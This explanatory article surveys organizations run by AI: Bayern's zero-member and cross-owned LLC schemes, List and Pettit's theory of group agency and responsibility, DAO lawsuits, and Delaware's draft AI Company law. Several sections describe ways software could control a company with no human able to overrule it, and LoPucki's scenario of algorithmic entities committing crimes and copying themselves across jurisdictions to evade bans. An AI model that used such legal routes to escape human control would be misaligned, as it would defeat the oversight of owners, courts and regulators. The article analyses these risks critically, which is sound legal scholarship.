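# Organizations run by AI: zero-member companies, algorithmic entities and group agency

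## Companies as legal persons and as group agents

An organization run by AI is a company, foundation or similar body in which software makes the decisions that owners, directors or managers normally make. Since 2014, legal scholars have argued that ordinary company law already allows such a body to exist without a human owner or manager, though whether they are right depends on statutes. It is a separate question whether such a company could be held responsible for its actions. Philosophers have a detailed theory of this kind of responsibility, but they developed it for groups of people. Both the legal and the philosophical work start from the ordinary company run by humans.

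### Legal persons and the LLC

A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued under the law. Human beings and corporations are legal persons; a robot is not, so nobody can put the title to a house in a robot's name. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern uses the term in this sense in *Autonomous Organizations* and leaves aside constitutional rights such as free speech. Under his formal definition, which requires even less, a legal person is anything to which the law can ascribe a right, a duty or a power, and different legal persons can have different ones. A legal person therefore need not be intelligent, conscious or morally valuable. In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) argues that companies should still have this status because they could not do their work without the power to own or rent premises, hire staff and go to court. He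 thinks these rights are justified by their usefulness to beings who matter in themselves, and he does not count firms among those beings.

The limited liability company, or LLC, is a flexible type of US company that founders create by filing a short document with a state. Its owners, called members, can run the company themselves or appoint managers, who need not own any of it. State laws generally allow one company to be a member or manager of another. "Limited liability" means that the company's debts are its own, so members and managers are not personally liable for them merely because of their role. They remain liable for their own wrongs and for any debts they have guaranteed.

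Most of what happens inside an LLC depends on its operating agreement, the contract that sets how the company runs and who or what makes its decisions. Bayern likens such an agreement to an algorithm that private parties carry out under court supervision. State law sets some limits that the agreement cannot remove. In California, according to the firm Underwood Law, an agreement cannot let a member or manager escape all liability or violate their fiduciary duty, the duty to act loyally and carefully for the company.

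An LLC ends through dissolution. After a triggering event, the company winds up its business, pays its creditors, distributes what is left to its members and ceases to exist. The usual triggers are an event named in the operating agreement, a decision of the members, a court order and, in many states, a set period in which the company has no members. The last trigger is a problem for the zero-member LLC, Bayern's design for a company whose last owner has left.

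A company can be formed in one place and do all its business in another. Under the internal affairs rule, courts settle disputes among a company, its owners and its managers by the law of the place of formation, wherever the lawsuit is filed. Suppose a member of a Delaware LLC based in New York sues one of its officers in New York for breach of fiduciary duty. According to New York Business Divorce (2013), a legal blog, the New York judge will ordinarily apply Delaware law, even where New York law differs materially.

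State statutes contain the same rule. Under the Arizona Legislature's *29-3104. Governing law*, Arizona law governs the internal affairs of an LLC and the liability of its members and managers in those roles. Under the state statute in PocketLaw's *Governing law*, companies formed elsewhere are governed by the law of the place where they were formed, and a difference between that law and the state's own does not prevent them from registering. California's version also covers the authority of members and managers to act for the company, though a commentator on JD Supra says that sloppy definitions make the provision nonsensical as written.

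The rule does not cover an injury to a passer-by, which is not an internal affair, and a company from another state still has to obey local criminal law. But the rule makes it much easier to govern a company in an unusual way, because only one jurisdiction has to permit it.

### Who owns the company and who decides

People use phrases like "AI-run company" for three different arrangements. In one, humans own and run the company and use AI as a tool. Bayern mentions an electricity utility whose software reads a meter and issues a binding bill that no employee has looked at. The utility's managers chose that software and can switch it off.

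Sometimes humans own a company that AI manages. Bayern imagines a book publisher that sets up a subsidiary in which an algorithm decides who may reuse the publisher's works. The publisher might promise its authors not to interfere, but it still owns the subsidiary.

At least in theory, a company can have no human owner or manager. In Bayern's example, a philanthropist who wants an algorithm to award grants long into the future could place the money in an entity with no owner and no human manager.

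The practical difference is who can step in when something goes wrong. Managers can overrule an AI tool. An owner can replace an AI manager, rewrite the operating agreement or dissolve the company. If there is neither an owner nor a human manager, only outsiders such as courts, creditors and whoever controls the computers can step in. A firm's success with AI tools is therefore weak evidence that a company could operate without any humans.

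### What makes a group an agent

Legal personhood determines what a company can own and owe, but not whether the company itself believes or wants anything. Statements about a company's beliefs or wants may be shorthand for statements about the people in it. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought they were. In his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist them.

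Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the opposite view of organized groups in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something with representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would have things be. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. This definition does not mention groups or humans. List accepts that even a thermostat can meet it, with a reading of the room's temperature, a target temperature and a switch for the heating. Human beings are much further along the same spectrum of agency.

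A group agent is a group organized so that it has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. List gives corporations, courts and states as examples. A crowd in a stampede is not a group agent, and neither are two people carrying a sofa downstairs, because their own shared intentions explain everything that happens. Pettit (2023) later named five elements of group agency: flexibility of purpose, acquiescence by individuals, authorizing a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment.

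List argues from two premises that group agents are real, and not just a convenient way of talking. The first is that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. The second is that if we have to ascribe a property to something to explain what it does, that is at least a provisional reason to think it has that property.

The first premise is the doubtful one. Irina Spiegel (2026) argues in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* that people merely synchronize their intentions, and that a mathematical account of how those intentions combine makes it unnecessary to posit a further entity. List and Pettit accept the mathematics but draw the opposite conclusion, because it shows that a group that reasons consistently must sometimes take a view that most of its members reject.

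### Three directors and a contract

Suppose three directors agree that their company should sign a contract if and only if the permit is valid and the supplier is solvent. They judge as follows.

| | Permit valid? | Supplier solvent? | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No director has reasoned incorrectly. Yet if the board decides each question by majority vote, it finds that the permit is valid and the supplier is solvent but refuses to sign, contrary to its own rule.

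The board could avoid this by voting only on whether to sign. It would then reject the contract, but it could not tell the supplier which condition had failed, since most directors think the permit is valid and most think the supplier is solvent. Or the board could vote on the two premises and derive the conclusion from them. Each premise passes two to one, so the board signs, although B and C both concluded that it should not.

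List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss the same pattern of votes in a three-judge court, where a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and a breach of it. In List's version, which has three conditions for liability, the court can reach a verdict that every judge rejects. Each judge rejects a different condition and so thinks the defendant is not liable. But two of the three judges accept each condition, so a court that votes on the conditions separately finds the defendant liable.

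It is tempting to blame majority voting. List and Pettit proved that the problem is more general. Take a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (the person accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts whatever follows). The group's judgments should have the same three properties. List and Pettit then put three conditions on the procedure that turns individual judgments into group judgments:

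- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what individuals judge about that proposition, and depends on it in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure meets all of these demands at once.

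The proof for three directors is short and does not assume majority rule. Let P be "the permit is valid" and Q "the supplier is solvent", so that signing corresponds to "P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the board must treat any two propositions with equally many supporters alike. In the table, P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the board must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", and deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which it has rejected.

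A group that wants coherent views therefore has to relax at least one condition, and List and Pettit discuss several options. Discussion might bring people's views closer together. Majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of voters can be lined up so that, on every question, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other. (A, B and C can't be lined up this way.) The group could give one person the final say, which breaches anonymity. It could also require a supermajority and accept having no view on some questions. With k questions, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k of the votes guarantees consistency. Here k is 3, so a proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes. On a board of three that means unanimity, and the board would reach no view on any of the questions.

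Voting on the premises relaxes systematicity, since the board settles some questions by a vote and others by deduction. This is often the most practical option, but people can disagree about which questions are the premises, and the procedure rewards strategic voting. For example, Director B, who thinks the permit is valid but opposes signing, can block the contract by voting that the permit is invalid.

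The group's attitudes still supervene on its members' attitudes, meaning that with the procedure held fixed, the first cannot differ unless the second do. But the board's view on an issue depends on more than the directors' views on that issue. On a second hypothetical board, A again accepts both premises while B and C reject both. The vote on signing is the same as before, with A for and B and C against, but this board rejects both premises and does not sign, whereas the original board signs. Each director's whole set of judgments is therefore needed to work out what a board concludes about signing. In *Group Agency and Supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit call this relation "setwise" as opposed to "proposition-wise".

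Philosophers dispute how much follows about the reality of groups. According to *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012), List and Pettit invalidly infer that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals and cannot be predicted from them. The objection looks right about prediction, at least, since anyone who knows the three directors' judgments and the procedure can calculate what the board will do. The example still rules out Quinton's simple translation, on which "the board thinks so" means that most directors think so.

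### Holding a group responsible

If a board can make a decision that most of its directors oppose, blaming the directors individually may not account for everything the board does. The sinking of the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise in the English Channel in 1987, which killed almost two hundred people, raises a similar worry. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but List recounts that nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the harm.

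List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap. In his view, an undesirable gap does not prove that the company was responsible, because it may be an unfortunate fact about morality that no one is responsible for some harms. The company has to qualify as the kind of thing that can be responsible.

*Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* (Adam Piovarchy, 2023) quotes three conditions for holding an agent responsible from List and Pettit's book. The agent must face a normatively significant choice, one between doing something good or bad, right or wrong. It must have the understanding and access to evidence needed to judge its options. It must also have the control needed to choose between them. Piovarchy applies the conditions to Volkswagen's violation of emissions laws. Extra emissions harm other people, the company could assess that harm, and it was free to comply.

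List's control condition requires at least that the agent has real alternatives and that its own intentional state makes the difference to what it does. A person's reflex or spasm fails this test. The three directors' company controls the signing if it signs because the board's procedure resulted in a decision to sign, but it doesn't control a clerk's posting the wrong envelope.

Piovarchy thinks the control condition excuses too much. He imagines a company whose constitution forbids it to consider environmental reasons. The company destroys a forest and cannot do otherwise, so the condition excuses it, yet its inability to care about the forest seems to be exactly what people would blame it for. He proposes blaming a group when its actions reflect objectionable judgments, whether or not it could have acted differently. List and Pettit mention that such groups are possible but doubt that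 they will often arise. That seems optimistic, since founders can write more or less what they like into a company's constitution. It would help to adopt List's later suggestion that, before a powerful organization receives its charter or license, it must demonstrate procedures that make it fit to be held responsible. Blaming the company does not excuse the people who designed it, authorized its conduct or carried out its decisions. On List's account, they can also be responsible for their own roles.

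List and Pettit also use the word "control" for a demand that a group leave its members control over matters that are properly theirs. "Members" here means the agents who make up the group, such as the directors on the board, not the owners of an LLC. The contents list in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Group Agency* puts this demand, "The Control Desideratum", among the chapters on organizational design, and responsibility in a separate part on the normative status of groups. Either kind of control can exist without the other. A sect that dictates whom its followers marry may be fully in control of what it does, and so answerable for it, while its followers have very little control over their own lives. A debating club may leave its members free but be unable to carry out any decision.

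## Legal arguments that software can already control a company

Shawn Bayern argues that software, which is not a legal person, can act through an LLC whose operating agreement commits the company to doing whatever the program decides. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, began with software that earns and spends Bitcoin, which it can hold without a bank account in anyone's name. Such software could run a network of vending machines and pay people to restock them, but it would need to act through a legal person to own the machines or sue a supplier.

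### Bayern's four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the procedure as follows:

1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the program determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the program's hardware and any intellectual property rights that restrict its use.
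4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

If this works, the LLC continues to exist with a program making its decisions, and nobody inside the company can overrule the program. The program still isn't a legal person, but it controls a company that is, which Bayern calls a very close surrogate for legal personhood.

Steps 1 and 3 raise no legal difficulty. Single-owner companies are routine now, although lawyers once considered them a loophole. Step 2 is a little more contentious. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts already enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make this one as definite as necessary. Nobody can list in advance everything an adaptable AI system will decide, but the agreement only has to specify how to tell what the system has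 decided.

For the same reason, the program need not be intelligent. Bayern, Burri and colleagues write in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that an operating agreement can adopt the state or actions of any physical system as the acts of the company. The system only needs an output that a court could verify. An escrow program that releases a payment when a delivery arrives would qualify, and so would a written procedure that people carry out by hand. "Even the simplest software can have a role to play in the legal system," Bayern said in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021). He wanted to avoid the question of how intelligent a machine must be before it deserves legal standing, because he expects the law to lag behind the technology if it waits for philosophers to agree.

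A very simple program would have trouble in court, though. If someone sues the company and nobody responds, the plaintiff can win by default. Bayern suggests the founder could hire a lawyer in advance whose only authority would be to defend lawsuits.

A company controlled by software is still subject to the law. Regulators can prohibit what it does, people can sue it, and the state can start proceedings to dissolve it. The founder doesn't escape all liability by leaving. In his 2014 essay, Bayern points out that a designer who carelessly released a dangerous program could still have to pay for the harm. He leaves open whether courts could police fraud by such a company, because fraud requires human intent.

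### Can an LLC outlive its last member?

The main legal dispute is over step 4. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in a series of blog posts and a 2019 article in the *Nevada Law Journal* that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. As Bayern quotes him, "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless." Scherer relied partly on statutory definitions, such as New York's, which describes an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons." He also thought that courts would reject a memberless LLC as absurd, because the law exists to order human activities and relations.

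The most important text is the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that several states have adopted. It lists "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members" among the events that dissolve an LLC. On its own, this rule would give a zero-member LLC three months before it had to start winding up.

But the act also lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. In 2014, Bayern acknowledged that the omission might be an oversight. By 2019 he could cite the official comment on the act's 2013 revision, according to which all the rules in the section on dissolution are defaults, except those on dissolution by a court or by the state. He therefore reads the act as allowing an operating agreement to extend the 90 days indefinitely.

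Some states are more explicit. New York's default period is 180 days, but Bayern and colleagues quote a clause that permits any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement." Virginia sets no default limit at all.

Bayern has several replies to the argument from definitions. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires," and a later section of the same statute provides for LLCs that temporarily have no members. The Uniform Law Commission, which writes the model acts, has told its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive rules out of definitions. Its LLC act lets people form a company before it has any members, so that lawyers can keep "shelf" companies ready for future clients.

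These replies show that a memberless LLC isn't a contradiction in terms, but it's less clear that one can last forever. Bayern's example of an LLC losing its last member is a family company whose surviving parent dies, leaving the children thirty days to decide whether to join. A shelf company is also expected to get an owner eventually. A court could accept that the parties may extend the period without an owner and still hold that the legislature never meant to allow a company that will not have an owner again. The wording of the statutes favors Bayern, but their apparent purpose gives Scherer's side some support.

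Bayern responds to the concern about absurdity by asking how the question would reach a judge. He imagines a robot that uses its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that a robot controls the company. They may dislike living next to a robot, but it is hard to say what legal wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if a court undoes the sale. Even a ruling that the LLC had dissolved would only start the process of winding up its affairs, which can take years.

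This works well against the neighbors, but the founder's heirs or creditors would have a better reason to sue, because they might get the company's assets if step 4 failed.

Bayern's 2019 essay cites no court ruling on a company set up this way. The cases it cites concern ordinary companies and general questions of interpretation, so he and Scherer are both predicting what a court would do. Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon* goes too far in presenting the legal framework for zero-member LLCs as already in place. Still, because of the internal affairs rule, Bayern needs only one state's courts to agree with him.

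### Two fallbacks

If the law requires an LLC to have a member, Bayern suggests using another LLC. The founder creates companies A and B, gives both an operating agreement that defers to the program, makes each a member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each company is then the other's only member, so neither has a human owner.

Corporate law has rules against a version of this. In Delaware, for example, a corporation can't vote its own shares through a subsidiary it controls. LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and Bayern adds that neither company would need to vote anyway, since the program makes the decisions. Lynn LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, calls Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless LLCs "questionable" but accepts that a pair of LLCs would work. His acceptance is significant because he thinks the consequences could be catastrophic and would presumably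 have welcomed a legal obstacle. A judge who found a memberless LLC absurd might dislike the pair just as much, but would find it harder to name a rule it breaks.

The other fallback keeps human members but makes it practically impossible for them to act. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers to one another, who each receive a small fee for joining. Any new business decision or change to the operating agreement needs the consent of 990 of them, and the founder pays twenty members to promise that they will always vote no. Eleven refusals block a proposal, so nothing can pass.

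A more realistic version has four members who all support the project. They agree that interfering with the program requires a unanimous vote, and they sign separate contracts not to interfere or ask a court to dissolve the company. This protects the program better than keeping the founder as the sole member, who could normally rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money.

Courts can dissolve an LLC whose members are deadlocked, but they rarely do. A New York appeals court has held that the test is whether the company can still achieve its purpose under its operating agreement. A company whose program is running as planned would probably pass. But blocking amendments leaves people with more control than cross-ownership does, because the company still has human owners and the four supporters could release one another from their promises if they all changed their minds.

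Bayern also notes that people could lie by naming a member who does not exist or by showing a court a different agreement. Operating agreements are private, so outsiders would seldom find out.

### Why LoPucki expects crime

LoPucki calls a legal entity with no human controllers an "algorithmic entity." His definition requires that the algorithm make the entity's decisions without human participation and that whoever wrote the algorithm can no longer modify it. He expects such entities to do best in crime, and his argument begins with what a criminal program could not do without a company.

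A program could encrypt people's files and demand a ransom in bitcoin. It would struggle to spend the money, because it could not rent an office, open a bank account or sue anyone who cheated it. It could pretend to be human, but that would involve fraud, and someone might eventually want to meet the person. Controlling a company would give the program a lawful identity. Businesses are used to dealing with companies through changing employees and agents, so nobody would find it odd that the owner never appeared.

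LoPucki then argues that such a company would have advantages over human criminals. It would feel no sympathy for its victims unless someone had programmed it to. The police could not imprison it, and it would have no friends or relatives to shame it. It could also copy itself by forming another company and duplicating its software. Suppose it had a copy in each of ten jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction was 90 percent likely to ban algorithmic entities. On average, one copy would survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 65 percent.

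He offers several reasons why people would launch these entities, including terrorism, philanthropy and curiosity. The most worrying may be the wish to avoid liability. A founder could tell a program to maximize profits, give up control and let it choose the method. If the program then arranged a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it. Bayern's point that careless designers remain liable could still apply, since carelessness is easier to prove than intent, but the founder might face only a lesser charge.

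These claims are predictions, and LoPucki gives no example of an algorithmic entity in operation. He makes a good case that punishment would deter such an entity less than it deters people. But this doesn't show that most of them would turn to crime, because that also depends on what their founders want and how well software competes in honest business. Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre have since given a similar warning about what they call M-corps.

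### Four weaknesses in company law

LoPucki argues that four features of company law leave people exposed to this threat. He has much better evidence for these than for the crime wave.

One argument is that algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of legal entity. LoPucki tested part of this claim by forming a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, whose charter said that it would have no board of directors and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware accepted the charter and later an annual report that named no director, and it still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. The test shows that a corporation can get through Delaware's filing system without naming a human director. However, LoPucki did not put an algorithm in charge, and a filing office's acceptance does not establish that a court would find the arrangement valid.

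LoPucki also studied company law in the Cayman Islands, China, Germany, India, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and a free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. None allows a company without members, but all allow one company to own another. Most require some human representative, and he thinks an algorithm could usually hire one and replace anyone who disobeyed. Compliant directors are available, and the busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. But LoPucki acknowledges that directors who merely follow a shareholder's orders are breaking the law almost everywhere, so for companies that need human directors, he has shown only that algorithmic control is feasible.

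Another weakness is that a company can escape its governing law by merging into a company elsewhere, selling its assets to one, or in some places converting directly into a foreign company. All of the eight jurisdictions except China and Japan allowed at least one way in and out. The company's buildings and bank accounts need not move, but a government can still seize whatever remains in its territory, which limits the benefit of migrating.

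The third problem is that governments often don't know who controls the companies they create. LoPucki cites an experiment in which J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. This is strong evidence that people can control companies anonymously, but that a program could do the same is only a reasonable inference.

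Finally, jurisdictions compete to sell charters, the legal permission to exist as a company. In the mid-2000s, fees and taxes from companies supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's state revenue. LoPucki concludes that a state that banned algorithmic control would lose business to its rivals without stopping anyone. His claim that governments will therefore fail to act is a political forecast, but he also mentions that European Union countries had begun to require companies to disclose their real owners. Delaware's 2026 draft bill for companies with an AI manager only partly fits the forecast, because it would still require an owner.

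LoPucki thinks prevention would take four changes. Governments would have to regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and checking for them. They would also have to ban algorithmic control of legal entities, make every entity reveal the humans who ultimately own or control it, and trace international payments automatically as they happen. He doubts they will do this in time, and argues that effective reform would require ending the competition for charters.

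The history of ownership disclosure in the United States partly supports LoPucki's pessimism. In 2018, he cited an estimate that an earlier disclosure bill had a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress did pass a disclosure law in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting.

### Bayern's answer

Bayern gave his main answer before LoPucki's article appeared, in a 2015 article that LoPucki quotes. He argued that software can already do nearly everything a memberless company would allow if it has "a single willing collaborator that is already a legal person," so removing the collaborator adds little risk. LoPucki responds that a human collaborator has a conscience, however weak, and can go to prison. That is a real difference, but how much it matters depends on how often collaborators would step in, and neither Bayern nor LoPucki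 has evidence about that.

In 2019, Bayern described LoPucki's reaction as "honest horror" and put off discussing the overall dangers, but he argued that the law should respond to abuse by punishing it. He notes that people have used ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive real estate, yet nobody concludes that LLC statutes are absurd. He also sees benefits, since a business with no owner to pay might charge less and a donor might trust software more than future trustees. In his 2021 book, Bayern maintains that the prospect is less frightening than it sounds, although one chapter, *The Limitations and Legal Implications of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), outlines ways these organizations will strain existing law.

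Shawn Bayern has continued to write on the subject, and in July 2026 Florida State University College of Law announced that the journal *Laws* had featured his article "Autonomous Organizations and the Decline of Anthropocentric Law" (*Professor Shawn Bayern*, 2026).

Bayern's least convincing claim is that legislatures could repeal or amend the LLC statutes if they disliked the results. He also says that one permissive state is enough, that founders can choose the most favorable jurisdiction, and that people could hide the arrangement even where it was illegal. If he is right on those points, a single legislature could do very little, which is what LoPucki fears.

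## What courts, draft laws and AI-run businesses show

Bayern and Scherer could only predict how a judge would treat a company with no members. The closest thing US courts have dealt with is the decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). Several legislatures have since written rules for organizations managed by software.

### DAOs in court

A DAO runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. Those computers carry out a published contract's instructions whenever a transaction meets its conditions. Token holders usually govern the DAO by voting. One might propose paying a programmer $50,000 from the treasury, and if enough tokens back the proposal, the code releases the money automatically. Each token normally carries one vote, so a few founders and investors who hold many tokens can often decide the outcome.

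A DAO therefore automates the execution of decisions more than the decisions themselves. Most DAOs still have human members, in the sense that people hold tokens and vote. People also write the code and run the website that customers use. Outsiders can sometimes intervene too. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in an early fund called The DAO and drained about 3.6 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Most of Ethereum's users then switched to a version of the ledger that returned the money.

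Many DAOs never register as companies, so judges have had to decide what they are in law. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO, whose software let people make leveraged trades in cryptocurrency. The founders had run the business through an LLC, then handed control to the DAO in 2021. The regulator argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association of the token holders who had voted, and that it was offering illegal trades without registering. Summer Mersinger, one of the agency's commissioners, dissented because this definition made people liable for voting.

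The regulator served the lawsuit through the website's help chat and a post on the DAO's forum. William Orrick, the federal judge in San Francisco, also had the regulator serve the two founders as token holders, and he accepted that the DAO could be sued. Nobody came to court to defend it. In June 2023 he entered a default judgment that imposed a $643,542 penalty, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website shut down.

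Users of bZx, an earlier name for the same project, filed a private lawsuit after a hacker tricked a developer into giving up access and stole about $55 million. They claimed the DAO was a general partnership and had been negligent. A general partnership arises when two or more persons run a business for profit as co-owners, even if they never meant to form one. Each partner is personally liable for its debts. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego found the partnership theory plausible enough for the case to continue.

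An investor who had lost money on Lido DAO's tokens sued the DAO, which pools customers' ether to earn rewards, and four investment firms that he said were its partners. He argued that the tokens were unregistered securities. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria let the claims proceed against Lido and three of the firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. He dismissed the claims against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the investor had not alleged that it took a meaningful part in running the DAO.

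The bZx and Lido rulings decided only that the claims could go forward, and the Ooki judgment came without a defense from the DAO. Still, in each case the judge was unwilling to let software shield the people behind it from a plaintiff. That approach would not work if no person or company held the tokens, because there would be no partners to pursue. A zero-member LLC would also be registered, so a plaintiff could sue it by name and would not need the partnership theory.

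### Statutes that let an algorithm manage

In 2021, Wyoming allowed DAOs to register as a special kind of LLC. The original statute let founders choose whether the members or an algorithm, in the form of a smart contract, would manage the company. An algorithmically managed DAO could register only if someone could update its smart contracts. Amendments in 2022 required management by the members, either alone or together with smart contracts.

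The Marshall Islands' 2022 act follows the original Wyoming model and lets either members or an algorithm manage the company. Both laws assume an LLC with at least one member. They show that legislators will accept software as a manager, but they are little help to someone who wants a company without owners. No one has tested whether two companies formed under these laws could own each other, as in Bayern's fallback for ordinary LLCs.

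### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's proposal concerns AI agents specifically. In July 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution to develop a "sandbox," or supervised trial, for AI, according to Delaware News (2025). The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) created a subcommittee to work on it. At an early meeting, GovTech reported, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez said an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC under current rules because those rules contain various "human touches." Bayern's procedure avoids that problem because a human founder files the papers.

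The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2, 2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which would have exactly one owner and an AI agent as its manager. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes. If the company loses its agent, the owner must run the business and appoint a replacement within 30 days.

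Under the draft, the owner can still retrain the agent, change the company's stated purpose or dissolve the company. Only the owner may start a lawsuit in the company's name to enforce its rights, although the draft's principal author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told the news outlet Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits.

Bayern's design would fail at step 4 under the draft, because an AIC dissolves when it has no owner and an operating agreement cannot change that rule. The model LLC act has no such restriction on changing its 90-day rule.

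### Could the owner be a company without humans?

The draft does allow an AIC to be owned by another entity, and neither its general rules nor its sandbox rules require a human owner further up the chain. Under the general rules, the owner can be a human being or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. The only company they expressly exclude is another AIC. During the trial, the sandbox rules accept only entities as owners, so a human being could not own an AIC directly.

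A zero-member LLC formed in Delaware might therefore qualify, if it can exist. Under Delaware's LLC statute, a company that has lost its last member dissolves unless a successor joins within 90 days or another period set in the operating agreement, so Bayern's argument and the doubts about it both apply. Dissolution would have more serious consequences here, because an entity stops being an AIC's owner as soon as it dissolves, and the AIC then has to wind up as well. Bayern's pair of LLCs that own each other would be a safer choice.

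A literal reading allows an even shorter route. A founder's LLC could form an AIC, and the founder could then transfer the LLC to the AIC, so that the two own each other. The express ban on one AIC owning another would not cover this, because only one AIC is involved, but a court might well decide that it defeats the purpose of the ban. The arrangement would also have little financial backing, because the owner has to top up the AIC's capital and the LLC's only asset might be the AIC itself.

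Even so, an organization with no humans could not meet the draft's requirements. The AIC and its owner must give the company's registered agent, which receives legal papers, the name of a living human who acts for the owner as its "member representative." Applicants for the sandbox also need a human point of contact. But the representative needs no ownership stake, and no clause gives that person a right to overrule the software. A program that controlled the owner could presumably hire someone compliant, as LoPucki expected with company directors.

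Official discretion is the stronger obstacle. A committee chaired by the Secretary of State would decide who enters the sandbox, could add conditions and would not have to defend a refusal in court. Applicants would have to swear that they can shut the agent down. The committee seems unlikely to knowingly approve an owner with no humans behind it, but that would depend on its judgment and on what applicants disclose, because the ownership rules would not rule out such an owner.

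### Who pays when the software causes harm

An AIC's debts are its own. The draft also protects the owner against claims that the AIC was merely its instrument or agent, provided that the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the harm occurred. To meet that standard, the company must:

- be able to continue in business,
- have enough capital for the kind of business it does,
- pay its debts on time,
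- have assets worth more than its liabilities plus a minimum amount, and
- hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to it.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

The owner loses protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. "Willful" covers even an owner who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The owner is also liable if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. Other law still applies to the owner's own conduct, so a careless owner could face a negligence claim.

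The gap is harm that the software causes while doing its approved business, when a victim can't prove the owner was at fault. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and an AIC with $500,000 and no debts does $2 million of damage to a warehouse. If the victim can collect only from the company, $1.5 million goes unpaid. But the owner must also keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce that duty. The company would now need more than $2.1 million in assets, so on a literal reading the owner would have to add more than $1.6 million.

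That would leave very little of the liability shield. But another clause says an owner is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely for being the owner. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses, and the legislature would do better to settle the matter before passing the bill. If the duty to contribute prevails, what the victim can recover depends on whether the owner has money, and an ownerless shell might have none.

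The draft also addresses how a company run by software could commit a wrong that requires knowledge or intent, a problem that Bayern left open. A court would presume that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. For a modern language model, that could be an enormous range of facts. The court would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee.

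So if an agent sold a product after reading test results that showed it was dangerous, the company could hardly argue that no human employee had seen the results. The draft presumes intent only for the agent, but it also makes the agent a legal representative of the AIC, which gives a court a basis for attributing that intent to the company. These rules make lawsuits easier to bring, whether or not presumed intent amounts to real agency.

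### Supporters, critics and Congress

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay (2026) argue for the bill. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. They argue that a ban would not work and that autonomous businesses would move offshore or onto anonymous systems. They say a company that can be sued gives people "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. The state could meanwhile watch how such companies behave. Each test would last at most 24 months, and the sandbox would close after 30 months.

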